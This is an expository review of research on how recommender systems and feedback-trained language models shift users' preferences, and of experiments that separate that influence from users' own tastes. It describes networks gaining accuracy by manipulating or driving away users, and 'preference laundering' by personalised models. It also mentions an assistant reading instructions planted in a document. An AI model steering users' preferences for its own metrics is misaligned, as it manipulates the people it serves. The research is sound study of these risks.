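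Systems that keep learning may often end up in this state. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Without those conditions, it can fail to converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the restriction on how the model affects the data. It proves that any continuously updating algorithm converges to stability if it has sublinear regret, which means that its average error per round eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model.

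Monitors can also fail before the system is stable. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated streams of records in which a model's predictions changed what arrived next. DDM, which raises an alarm when errors increase, missed the drift in every scenario because the feedback made the model more accurate. ADWIN, which the paper classes as a detector of changes in the inputs, caught all but the weakest drift when paired with a model that caused drift, but it can't distinguish drift caused by the model from drift caused by something else.

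Their own detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with fixed ones. It splits the inputs into groups, assigns each group a single prediction, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If particular kinds of record become more common in whichever group receives a certain prediction, and the increase moves between groups with the swaps, the predictions are probably the cause. A streaming service could similarly promote documentaries to one group of viewers and then to another, and check whether any change in viewing moves with the promotion.

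The detector worked almost perfectly when the researchers added artificial feedback to data about drinking water and loans, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.172% of records were fraudulent. With no feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the significance level at 1%. Feedback in these simulations changes only how often each kind of record arrives, so the results are more relevant to users joining and leaving than to users changing their minds. The method also requires the service to deliberately make some wrong predictions, which is harmless when recommending films but not when deciding on loans.

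### One update of a preference

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user who comes to like more of what they already like. The user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers p_t, and the recommended item is a similar list q_t. Both have length 1. The match between them, p_t · q_t, is the user's affinity for the item. After each recommendation,

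p̃ = p_t + η (p_t · q_t) q_t

p_{t+1} = p̃ / ‖p̃‖

The number η controls how easily the user is swayed, and the second line rescales the result to length 1.

Suppose a viewer's preferences are 0.6 for documentaries and 0.8 for thrillers, and the service recommends a pure thriller, (0, 1). Her affinity for it is 0.8. With η = 0.5, the update adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her thriller score, which gives (0.6, 1.2). Dividing by the length of this vector, √(0.36 + 1.44) ≈ 1.34, gives new preferences of about (0.45, 0.89). After five such recommendations, they are about (0.10, 0.995).

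She has lost nearly all her interest in documentaries without seeing one. This is partly because the rescaling lets a taste for one genre grow only at the expense of others. A real viewer might well come to love thrillers and stay interested in documentaries.

The model also implies that good ratings are weak evidence that a service identified its users' preferences. If the service had recommended five documentaries instead, her affinity for documentaries would have climbed from 0.6 to 0.985. Either choice leaves her happy with the recommendations, but with opposite tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that repeatedly recommending any item for which a user has a positive initial affinity eventually produces nearly perfect ratings. If the service always recommends the item closest to a user's tastes from a small catalogue, users who start with different tastes converge on the same few items,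 which they call "mode collapse".

A recommender can estimate users' preferences accurately while changing them, so accurate estimates don't show that it left them unchanged. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse an algorithm that assumes preferences are fixed even though its recommendations change them. Under certain conditions, it still learns what the population prefers. Recommending apparent favourites instead of trying other items can polarise users, and the balance between the two significantly affects what they end up preferring.

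### Mere exposure and satiation

Psychologists have found effects that push in different directions. In the model of mere exposure by Curmei and colleagues, every recommendation moves the user a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item:

π_{t+1} = π_t + γ(v_t − π_t)

If a viewer scores thrillers at −0.8 and γ = 0.1, showing her a pure thriller raises the score to −0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = −0.62. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people come to dislike more strongly what they already dislike, so the same thriller would lower her score to about −0.89 if her documentary score was 0.6.

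In satiation, the opposite of mere exposure, people tire of what they get a lot of. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. In another, three 15-second viewings of a painting lowered people's enjoyment of it by about 12 points. Curmei and colleagues model such adaptation as a drift back to a fixed baseline, whatever the system recommends. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people quickly get bored when they receive very similar recommendations, but their model leaves out this effect.

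The experiments on songs and paintings lasted minutes, so they are a poor guide to how watching thrillers all spring affects viewers. But they mean that a service can't assume it knows which way it will shift preferences. Heavy promotion could raise demand for thrillers, lower it, or raise it in some viewers and lower it in others, leaving the average unchanged. Boredom may also wear off after a break, in which case the viewer's lasting preference never changed.

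Common measures of success may not reveal this influence either. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows users only items in the direction their estimated tastes just moved. Under the mere-exposure effect, where people come to like what they see repeatedly, this continually moves users' preferences around the range of possible tastes. By doing this, the recommender beat a standard one on both engagement and the diversity of what users consumed.

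### A simulated news site, 2020

Krueger and colleagues built a simulation in which a recommender could change both its users' interests and its user base. The simulated news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their type's interests. That type then becomes more interested in the top article's topic. The type's loyalty, which determines how often its users come back, rises or falls according to how much they liked the top article.

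The researchers could read both quantities directly, so they measured the two kinds of shift separately. They measured concept shift as the angle between each type's initial and current interests, and covariate shift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial and current mix of users.

One experiment compared two ways of training a small neural network to predict clicks. In ordinary training, one network learns from its own users. In population-based training, 20 networks learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the site, and every ten steps, copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the makeup of the user base change faster, and interests changed more overall. Under either method, the user base usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred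 steps.

This effect doesn't require planning. Each network was trained only to predict the next click, but the copying step favoured networks whose past recommendations had made their users easier to predict. A network can gain the same advantage just by losing the users who are hardest to predict. If half of a site's users click on the expected article 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the average accuracy is 70%. When the second half leaves, it rises to 90%, although nobody's interests have changed.

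Among equally accurate networks, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers suggest that only fairly accurate networks can exploit the opportunity to cause shift. If so, testing a weak early version of a recommender might miss the problem.

They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each network to a different copy of the site at every step, so that another network benefits from any change it causes. This worked in two much simpler tests, including one where making a deliberately bad prediction at one step makes a later target less variable and therefore easier to predict. In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift caused by population-based training, and it mainly made ordinary training worse. The researchers think it is unsuitable there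 because the copies of the site become increasingly different, so what works in one copy is wrong for another.

The simulation shows that a new training method can increase how much a news site changes its readers, even when the stated goal, accurate prediction, stays the same. It can't show that real news sites change their readers, because the researchers built that change into the simulation. Simulated readers always become more interested in the top story and never get bored.

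### Estimating the influence before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a three-step method for using existing logs to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences.

1. Train a network on past sequences of screens and choices. Given a user's history, the network estimates their next preferences.
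2. Convert those preferences into choice probabilities with an assumed choice model, and adjust the network until the choices that users actually made come out as likely.
3. To test a new recommender, let it fill a screen, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

The result needs a baseline, since people's tastes also change for other reasons. The researchers use "natural preference shifts", meaning the changes that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. They then measure how far the new recommender moves people from that baseline:

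D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

Here x_t is the item the user chose under the new recommender, u_t is their preferences under it, and u_t^safe is what their preferences would have been under the baseline. The formula measures how much less the user would have liked the same items if the new recommender hadn't influenced them.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which increased those users' engagement and gave a recommender an incentive to move people towards those tastes. The table gives totals per user, computed from the true preferences. The last column is the difference between the other two.

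| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by natural-shift preferences | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that its users would on balance have disliked if they had seen random recommendations instead. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. The penalty removed most of the shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might not accept.

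A real service would have to rely on estimated preferences. When the researchers evaluated the same long-term recommender with their learned model, they estimated engagement at 5.58 and the baseline figure at 2.05. The estimated distance was therefore 3.53 instead of 8.58. The method still ranked the penalised recommender as much safer than the unpenalised one. It seems useful for choosing between recommenders, but in this test it underestimated the influence by more than half.

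The distance measure D can also miss differences in preferences for things a user doesn't choose. Suppose a viewer chooses only thrillers. Under the new recommender, her preferences are −0.6 for documentaries and 0.8 for thrillers. Under the baseline, they would have been 0.6 and 0.8. D is zero because both sets of preferences give thrillers the same score, even though she now dislikes documentaries and would have liked them under the baseline.

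### What the method assumes

Estimating preferences from choices requires knowing the choice model in advance. In the simulation, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the screen multiplied by e^(β x·u), where x·u is how much the user likes the item and a higher β means less random choices. Suppose a viewer sees equal numbers of thrillers and documentaries and chooses thrillers 73% of the time. That fits a gap of 1 between her liking for the two genres if β = 1, but also a gap of 0.5 if β = 2. If the percentage rises, she may like thrillers more or may be choosing more carefully. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that estimates stayed close to the best possible with one moderately wrong choice model, but were worse with a less accurate one. They suggest using errors in predicted choices as a warning sign, but acknowledge that different preferences can produce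 the same choices, in which case there would be no warning.

Past recommendations must also have been varied. The researchers used three-quarters of their 10,000 simulated histories for training, and the recommendations in these histories were unusually varied. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random from a set of screens that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, a second recommender showed an even mix 80% of the time and one of those concentrated screens otherwise. As the researchers describe it, neither recommender took account of the user's earlier choices, so the data resembled those of a randomised experiment much more than an ordinary company's logs.

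Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline either. If 70% of a catalogue is thrillers, about 70% of random recommendations will be thrillers, so they reflect what the company chose to buy. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof that, under preference dynamics like theirs, a population that sees the same randomly chosen content almost surely becomes polarised. In Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, random recommendations instead pulled everyone towards weak preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random recommendations as a baseline because their ideal comparison, a user who could see and weigh everything available, doesn't exist.

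They also use "preference" to mean something narrower than a lasting disposition. They describe it as a hidden variable behind momentary behaviour and say it isn't well suited to capturing long-term preferences. Under this definition, a viewer's preferences would count as having changed if the viewer were in the mood for something silly.

### Why ordinary logs seldom identify induced change

The need for varied recommendations is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because a recommender's job is to show people what they already seem to like. Suppose a viewer's taste for thrillers changes each month according to

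next month's taste = taste + g × taste + a × (share of thrillers shown)

The number g is how fast the taste grows by itself, and a is the effect of the recommendations. If the service is good at its job, the share of thrillers it shows equals the viewer's taste. The equation then becomes

next month's taste = (1 + g + a) × taste

A taste that grows from 40% to 44% implies only that g + a = 0.1. The viewer may have been developing a love of thrillers herself while the service followed her taste (g = 0.1, a = 0). Or her taste might have stayed at 40% if the service hadn't changed it (g = 0, a = 0.1). Both explanations predict the same log for every viewer in every month, so more sessions wouldn't distinguish them.

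The service can distinguish a taste that grows by itself from one it is changing by showing some viewers a different share of thrillers for a reason unrelated to their tastes. Suppose it randomly picks half of the viewers whose preference for thrillers is 40% and shows them 60% thrillers for a month. If the taste was growing by itself, they reach 44%, like the other half. If the service was responsible, they reach 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 46%.

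Logs sometimes contain such variation by accident, for example when a fault shows everyone the same home page for a week. Usually, though, a viewer sees more thrillers because she watched more last month, because a friend's viewing on her account misled the recommender, or because the service runs a promotion at the time of year when people want thrillers anyway. An analyst can adjust for causes that the service recorded, but this requires viewers with the same history who saw different things, and a consistent recommender leaves very few. Experiments on real users deliberately create such differences in what they see.

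A model with a detailed enough rule for how tastes change may produce separate estimates of g and a from an ordinary log, but those estimates depend on the rule. For example, if the rule is mere exposure, where people come to like what they see often, but viewers are in fact getting bored, the model could attribute the change to the wrong cause and still fit the data well.

### Language models trained on feedback

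Developers refine language models using people's reactions to the models' answers, which creates a similar loop. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if different political groups use different models. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback based on American opinion surveys. One copy's feedback simulated an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's simulated the reverse. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

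The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of those differences may be due to chance in training, because the researchers had no pairs trained on the same audience for comparison. But chance doesn't easily explain why, in all five runs for each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

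In a smaller experiment with a single run per condition, the copies' answers diverged more as more simulated users gave feedback. They differed on 21% of questions with 10 users per training question and on 33% with 50. The audiences' opinions were the same throughout, so a model's answers can keep moving in one direction even when its users' opinions don't change. Training both copies on feedback from the whole population reduced the difference from 32% to 4%.

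People's choice of model could complete the feedback loop. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. When the team simulated these choices together with the training effects, the models attracted different audiences, learned from them and diverged further. The user base changed in a similar way in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. A provider could easily mistake the higher approval of a more like-minded audience for a change in what its users think.

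*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised models might gradually change their users' opinions in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering" because the result would look like the user's own wishes. The paper doesn't test whether this happens.

A system's effect on its users' preferences would be even harder to measure from chat logs than from viewing logs, because the chatbot writes much of the input. By a user's tenth message, the recorded input includes nine of the chatbot's replies. If those replies have talked the user into wanting a more expensive holiday, a statistical model that reads the whole conversation may predict the new wish accurately, and a test for concept shift would then miss the change in preference.

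## Experiments that separate a system's influence from users' own preferences

In a simulation, researchers can look up how a recommender changed its users' interests, as Krueger and colleagues did with their news site. With real people, they have to randomly give similar users different versions of a system, later measure everyone under the same conditions, and compare the groups.

The streaming service could have used this design to find out whether weekday viewers lost interest in documentaries on their own, as in story (b), or because of the spring promotion of thrillers, as in story (d). It would have promoted thrillers to only a random half of its viewers and compared the two halves in June.

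The comparison works only if both halves then see the same films. Suppose they chose documentaries at these rates.

| | Spring, different home pages | June, same home page |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the promotion | 25% | 34% |
| Didn't see it | 40% | 40% |
| Gap | 15 points | 6 points |

The spring gap includes both the effect of what was on the screen and any change in the viewers. In June the two halves differ only in what they saw before, so the 6-point gap must come from a change in the viewers. The other 9 points probably came from what was on the screen in spring, though some may reflect a change in the viewers that had worn off by June. If the service used one session from each of 1,000 viewers per half, 6 points would be about 2.8 standard errors, so detecting a smaller effect reliably would take many more viewers. The service would also have to check for selective dropout, in case the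 promotion drove documentary fans away.

### Holdout groups

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a service keeps on an older or simpler version of its system, often for months. The service can then record how people behave without the new version, which an ordinary log doesn't show, though earlier versions may still affect these users' behavior.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, mentions a set of "long-term hold out" users whom Spotify left out of experiments on its app's home page. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, says companies often keep such groups running for a long time and then end them without having learned anything. It recommends a holdout only when there is a clear question, such as whether people will use a feature differently over time or whether a large early effect will last. A holdout meant to detect induced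 preference change would meet that condition.

Long tests can reveal effects that short ones miss. In a Spotify experiment reported in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), users stayed in the same randomly assigned group throughout. By the eighth week, those whose podcast recommendations were optimized for long-term listening spent 1.7% more minutes on podcasts. Early measurements might severely underestimate the long-run effect, according to the paper.

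But a longer test doesn't by itself show whether users' preferences changed or only their recommendations did. Spotify's groups were still getting different recommendations in week eight, so the extra listening could have come from better suggestions for unchanged tastes. The Netflix users studied by Zielnicki and colleagues were also still getting different recommendations.

### A final period of identical exposure

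Google's search advertising team found a way to separate a system's influence from users' own preferences. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines whether showing people more or worse adverts makes them less willing to click on adverts in general, an effect known as ads blindness. An ordinary test compares two versions of the search page, but the immediate difference between them varies with the season and with other updates to the system. These variations can be larger than the slow change in users, and the team found it basically impossible to remove them with a statistical model.

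Some experimenters add a "post-period" after the test, in which both groups get version A. Any difference that remains must come from what people experienced earlier. They also treat both groups identically for a period before the test to check that the groups started out alike. This check would also have been useful at Spotify in 2019, because the company assigned users to experiments in fixed batches, so people in the same batch had been through the same earlier experiments.

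A post-period gives no results until the main test ends, which at Google usually took about three months. To get results sooner, the team ran a second experiment alongside the first. Every day they picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally got version A and gave them version B for that day only. Both groups saw version B that day, but one had been seeing it for weeks and the other almost never had.

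| Comparison | What the two groups see now | What they saw before | Source of any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | A and B | A and B | The page, the users or both |
| Post-period | A and A | A and B | The users |
| Daily redraw | B and B | A and B | The users |

The team used the daily comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly along the curve

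change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If k is known, L can be forecast from an early measurement. For example, if half of the eventual change happens in the first 30 days, a gap of 2 points on day 30 implies an eventual gap of 4. The measurements are averages over many users, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

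Their longer paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes the change mainly to the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked, and of the pages those adverts led to. In response to the results, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

This is good evidence that a system changed its users, but not that it changed their preferences. Someone who has clicked on several bad adverts may expect the next one to be bad, which is a change in belief. They may also have formed a habit of ignoring that part of the page.

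A field experiment on film recommendations suggests that people's beliefs about films strongly affect what they watch. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that showing people a film made them more likely to watch it than a film from a held-out set, and that recommending it doubled this effect. Recommendations also changed what people said they expected of the films, and these expectations guided what they watched. After a spring of promoted thrillers, viewers might therefore keep choosing thrillers because they know more about which ones are good. Offering only unfamiliar thrillers in June wouldn't fully rule out this explanation, since learning that one film is good can raise expectations of similar films. The service would need to ask viewers what they expect of each film as well as record what they choose.

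### When the recommender remembers

Two groups given the same version of a personalised recommender can still see different things, because what it shows depends on what users did before.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a ranking boost to short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random tenth of users, between one and five in the morning, and stopped once a user had been served one of the videos. In the researchers' sample of 200,000 people, 18% of the treatment group were served one, compared with 2% of the control group.

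The campaign backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75% that week and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. When those users responded to the reminders, the system detected that interest and recommended more celebrity videos.

An analyst who treated the following weeks as a post-period would have concluded that the campaign had changed users' preferences. The researchers' explanation is that users already liked celebrities, and the campaign mainly changed the recommender's estimate of their preferences. Both explanations can be true, because weeks of extra celebrity videos might strengthen a liking that was weak at first.

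Holtz and colleagues found that the effects of personalised podcast suggestions faded. Their two-week experiment in 2019 covered 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. One group got podcast suggestions based on the music they listened to, and the other got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. The personalised suggestions increased podcast plays by 29%.

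Plays that began outside the home page, for example through search, also rose by 10%, although the experiment had changed nothing there. The researchers took this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for themselves. Alternatively, people may have found a podcast on the home page and returned to it through their library. Over the next two and a half months, the effects shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, both on the home page and elsewhere in the app. Two weeks of personalised suggestions therefore seem to have had little lasting effect on listening. But exposure wasn't constant over this period, because the home page showed podcasts much more often in some months than in others.

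The safest remedy is to measure choices on a screen that doesn't depend on a user's history. In June, the streaming service could show every viewer the same ten films in the same order, for just enough sessions to compare the groups.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Political experiments have tested whether feeds change what people think as well as what they click. In the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a feed ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement.

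Of these people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. One compared people who switched to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared people who switched to the chronological feed with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

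| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. People who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave more priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

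A small sample doesn't explain why switching off had no detectable effect. The estimate and its p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 needed to undo the effect of switching on. But the two experiments involved different kinds of people, because users had chosen their original feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Reweighting the data to match such characteristics didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may still have differed in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

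The researchers' own explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. The researchers also worked out that, at the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown 60% more posts by conservative accounts to people who had switched the algorithm on than to those who hadn't.

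The algorithm's effects could therefore last for two reasons. Seven weeks of posts may have changed people's minds, in which case their new views would survive without the posts. Alternatively, the accounts they now follow may keep supplying posts that sustain those views. In that case, the inputs have changed permanently even though the algorithm is off, and the new views might fade if the posts stopped.

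Following an account is also ambiguous evidence of preference. A user may follow a conservative activist because the feed changed their politics, or because it introduced them to someone they would always have liked.

The experiment couldn't separate these possibilities, since participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds. Returning everyone to the chronological feed wouldn't have been enough, because by then they followed different accounts. The researchers would have had to show everyone the same posts for a few weeks and then repeat the survey. Experiments in which people leave a platform come closer to separating the possibilities, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

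Partisanship did not change in either experiment. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that it is too rigid to change much over a short period. This matters for detecting preference change because party loyalty is more of a lasting disposition than an opinion on that summer's news is. The results are consistent with a feed that affects people's opinions of current events but not their deeper commitments, though seven weeks is too short to rule out a longer-term effect on those commitments.

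### Null results from Meta and YouTube

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

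This result matches the half of the X study that also found no effect, so it is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on political attitudes than it seemed before that study. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced people years earlier, through the pages they followed or the opinions they formed, three months without it might not have undone the effect. The effects of changing the feed could also have cancelled out, since people saw a larger share of political posts but spent less time reading.

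Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding influence, but for much less time. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a site they built to look like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. For a random half of participants, each list had three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. The rest got two of each. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, and answered questions about the policy roughly a week before and immediately afterwards.

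Slanted recommendations had almost no effect on attitudes, which the researchers scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions were both in the third experiment. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who got balanced ones, and moderates whose first video was conservative ended up 0.05 more conservative.

A null result means little unless the experiment could have detected an effect of a plausible size. These three experiments had an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Average attitudes would shift by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question. If attitude scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the detectable effects would be 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, so the experiments could have missed an effect as large as the one on X. The questions were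 sensitive enough to register some change, though, because moderates' attitudes responded to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, by two or three times the smallest detectable effect of the recommendations.

The recommendations also changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. The change in exposure is enough to explain these choices, because people who picked at random from the slanted lists would have shifted by about 12 points. An analyst with only the viewing log might have concluded instead that both groups were becoming more partisan.

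In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose which videos to watch. Some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, and others watched one that stayed equally extreme throughout. There was no detectable difference between the two sequences' effects on attitudes. Liu and colleagues point out that these experiments don't rule out an effect from watching such videos for months, or an effect on a small number of susceptible people.

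### Bots that imitate users

Bots can follow recommendations for much longer than volunteers will. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used bots to ask how partisan a person's viewing would be if they only followed YouTube's suggestions. They took the viewing histories of 125 "focal users" from a panel of Americans, deliberately including many who watched far-right videos.

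For each history, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar. With repeats, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. The researchers then subtracted:

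preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

For all three rules, real users on average watched more partisan material than they would have by following recommendations alone, and the difference was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences play the main role and that the recommender, if anything, moderates what they watch. This conclusion applies to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm changes.

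The subtraction is a sound way to measure what the recommender currently offers, but it can't measure induced preference change, because a bot has no preferences that could change. After 60 far-right videos, a person might want more of them or be sick of them, but the bot keeps applying its rule.

The "preference" term in the formula also includes any earlier influence from the platform. Suppose a man's videos originally averaged 0.02 on the partisanship scale, and years of recommendations raised this to 0.10. If YouTube's suggestions to him now average 0.06, the formula gives him a preference of 0.04 and makes the recommender look moderating. It gives the same result for a man whose viewing already averaged 0.10 before he ever used YouTube. The real user may also have watched some videos only because YouTube suggested them that day, so even his current viewing doesn't show what he would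 watch without recommendations.

People who had just watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more partisan material than bots with the same history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret such a burst as a sign that the person's preferences have changed. The comparison with bots makes it unlikely that the recommender was simply serving more of the same kind of video. But a week of dramatic political news could also lead someone to watch partisan channels for a while, with no lasting change in what they want.

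Bots are well suited to a different task, measuring how long past viewing affects recommendations. In a further experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. An experimenter who wanted to compare people under identical exposure on YouTube could use such figures to decide how long to wait after the treatment, or could conclude that waiting is impractical because past viewing affects the homepage for too long.

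### Testing an assistant's influence

Suppose a travel company wants to know whether its AI assistant makes customers want more expensive holidays. It could randomly give half of them an assistant that praises luxury hotels and the other half one that describes all hotels neutrally, then ask everyone to choose from the same ten holidays. If 40% of the first group and 30% of the second choose a luxury holiday, the praise has raised that share by 10 percentage points, but some of the increase may come from politeness or the memory of a vivid description rather than a change in what customers want.

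The company would therefore have to offer the same choice again a month later. Until then, both groups should use the neutral assistant, which should have no access to the earlier conversations. Otherwise it might read that a customer had liked a luxury hotel and suggest another, just as the accounts a user follows on X keep supplying posts after the algorithm is turned off. If the gap is still 4 points after a month, 40% of the effect has lasted without the assistant reinforcing it. The company would also need answers from customers who had stopped using the assistant.

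### Attitudes and preferences

Few of the experiments on real platforms measured people under the same conditions after treating them differently.

| Researchers | Difference in treatment | Conditions at the last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Number and ranking of adverts, about three months | Same search page | Lasting change in clicks on adverts |
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcast suggestions, two weeks | No experimental suggestions, but varying exposure to podcasts | Effects shrank or disappeared |
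| Luo and colleagues | Boosted celebrity videos, one week | Same rules, but a recommender that had learned from the boost | Higher use for weeks |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Feed on X, seven weeks | Different feeds | Attitudes shifted only when the algorithm was switched on |
| Guess and colleagues | Feeds on Facebook and Instagram, three months | Different feeds | No significant change in attitudes |
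| Liu and colleagues | Slant of recommendations, 23 minutes | Survey immediately after viewing | Very little change in attitudes |

Together, these experiments give strong evidence that recommendations change what people see and choose, and some evidence that a feed can shift political opinions slightly within weeks. They don't show that recommenders have little influence on preferences, because the null results come from treatments that were very short or that removed an algorithm people had already used for a long time. They also don't show a lasting change of preference. The Google experiments come closest to showing one, but a change in clicks on adverts may reflect trust or habit instead.

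The political studies also measured attitudes, which are opinions that don't necessarily rank one option above another. Some of the questions come close to measuring preferences. People who rank immigration above healthcare as a priority are comparing options, and someone who supports a higher minimum wage presumably prefers it to the current one. Answers to other questions depend mostly on beliefs about the facts. Someone who reads that the investigations into Donald Trump broke the rules may start to call them unacceptable without changing their mind about how the law should treat politicians.

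Attitudes are a particularly poor guide to the preferences a recommender tries to track. Someone can watch political videos for months without changing their mind about gun control, yet come to prefer political videos to the cookery programmes they used to watch. The survey questions in the YouTube experiments would have missed this change, which would matter most for choosing the next video. Researchers could detect it by showing both groups the same page of politics, cookery and sport videos several weeks after the treatment and recording what each group chose to watch.

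## How AI assistants with memory judge an apparent change of mind

The travel company could wait a month and compare two groups of customers, but an assistant that remembers its users often has to react at once to a single sentence from one person. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has stored a user's preference for detailed technical explanations and then, in the sixth week, reads that the user now wants short summaries with no code.

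### Four explanations for one sentence

The user may have become a manager and no longer need the detail. She may want short answers only for the morning team meeting. She may have been joking about the assistant's very long last reply. Or someone else may have written the sentence in a document that the assistant read during a task.

| Explanation | What the assistant should do | Effect on its memory |
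|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | Revise | Short summaries replace detailed explanations |
| Wish for one task or setting | Narrow | Short summaries for meetings, detail for everything else |
| Joke | Ignore | None |
| Someone else's text | Set aside | None, unless the user later says the same |

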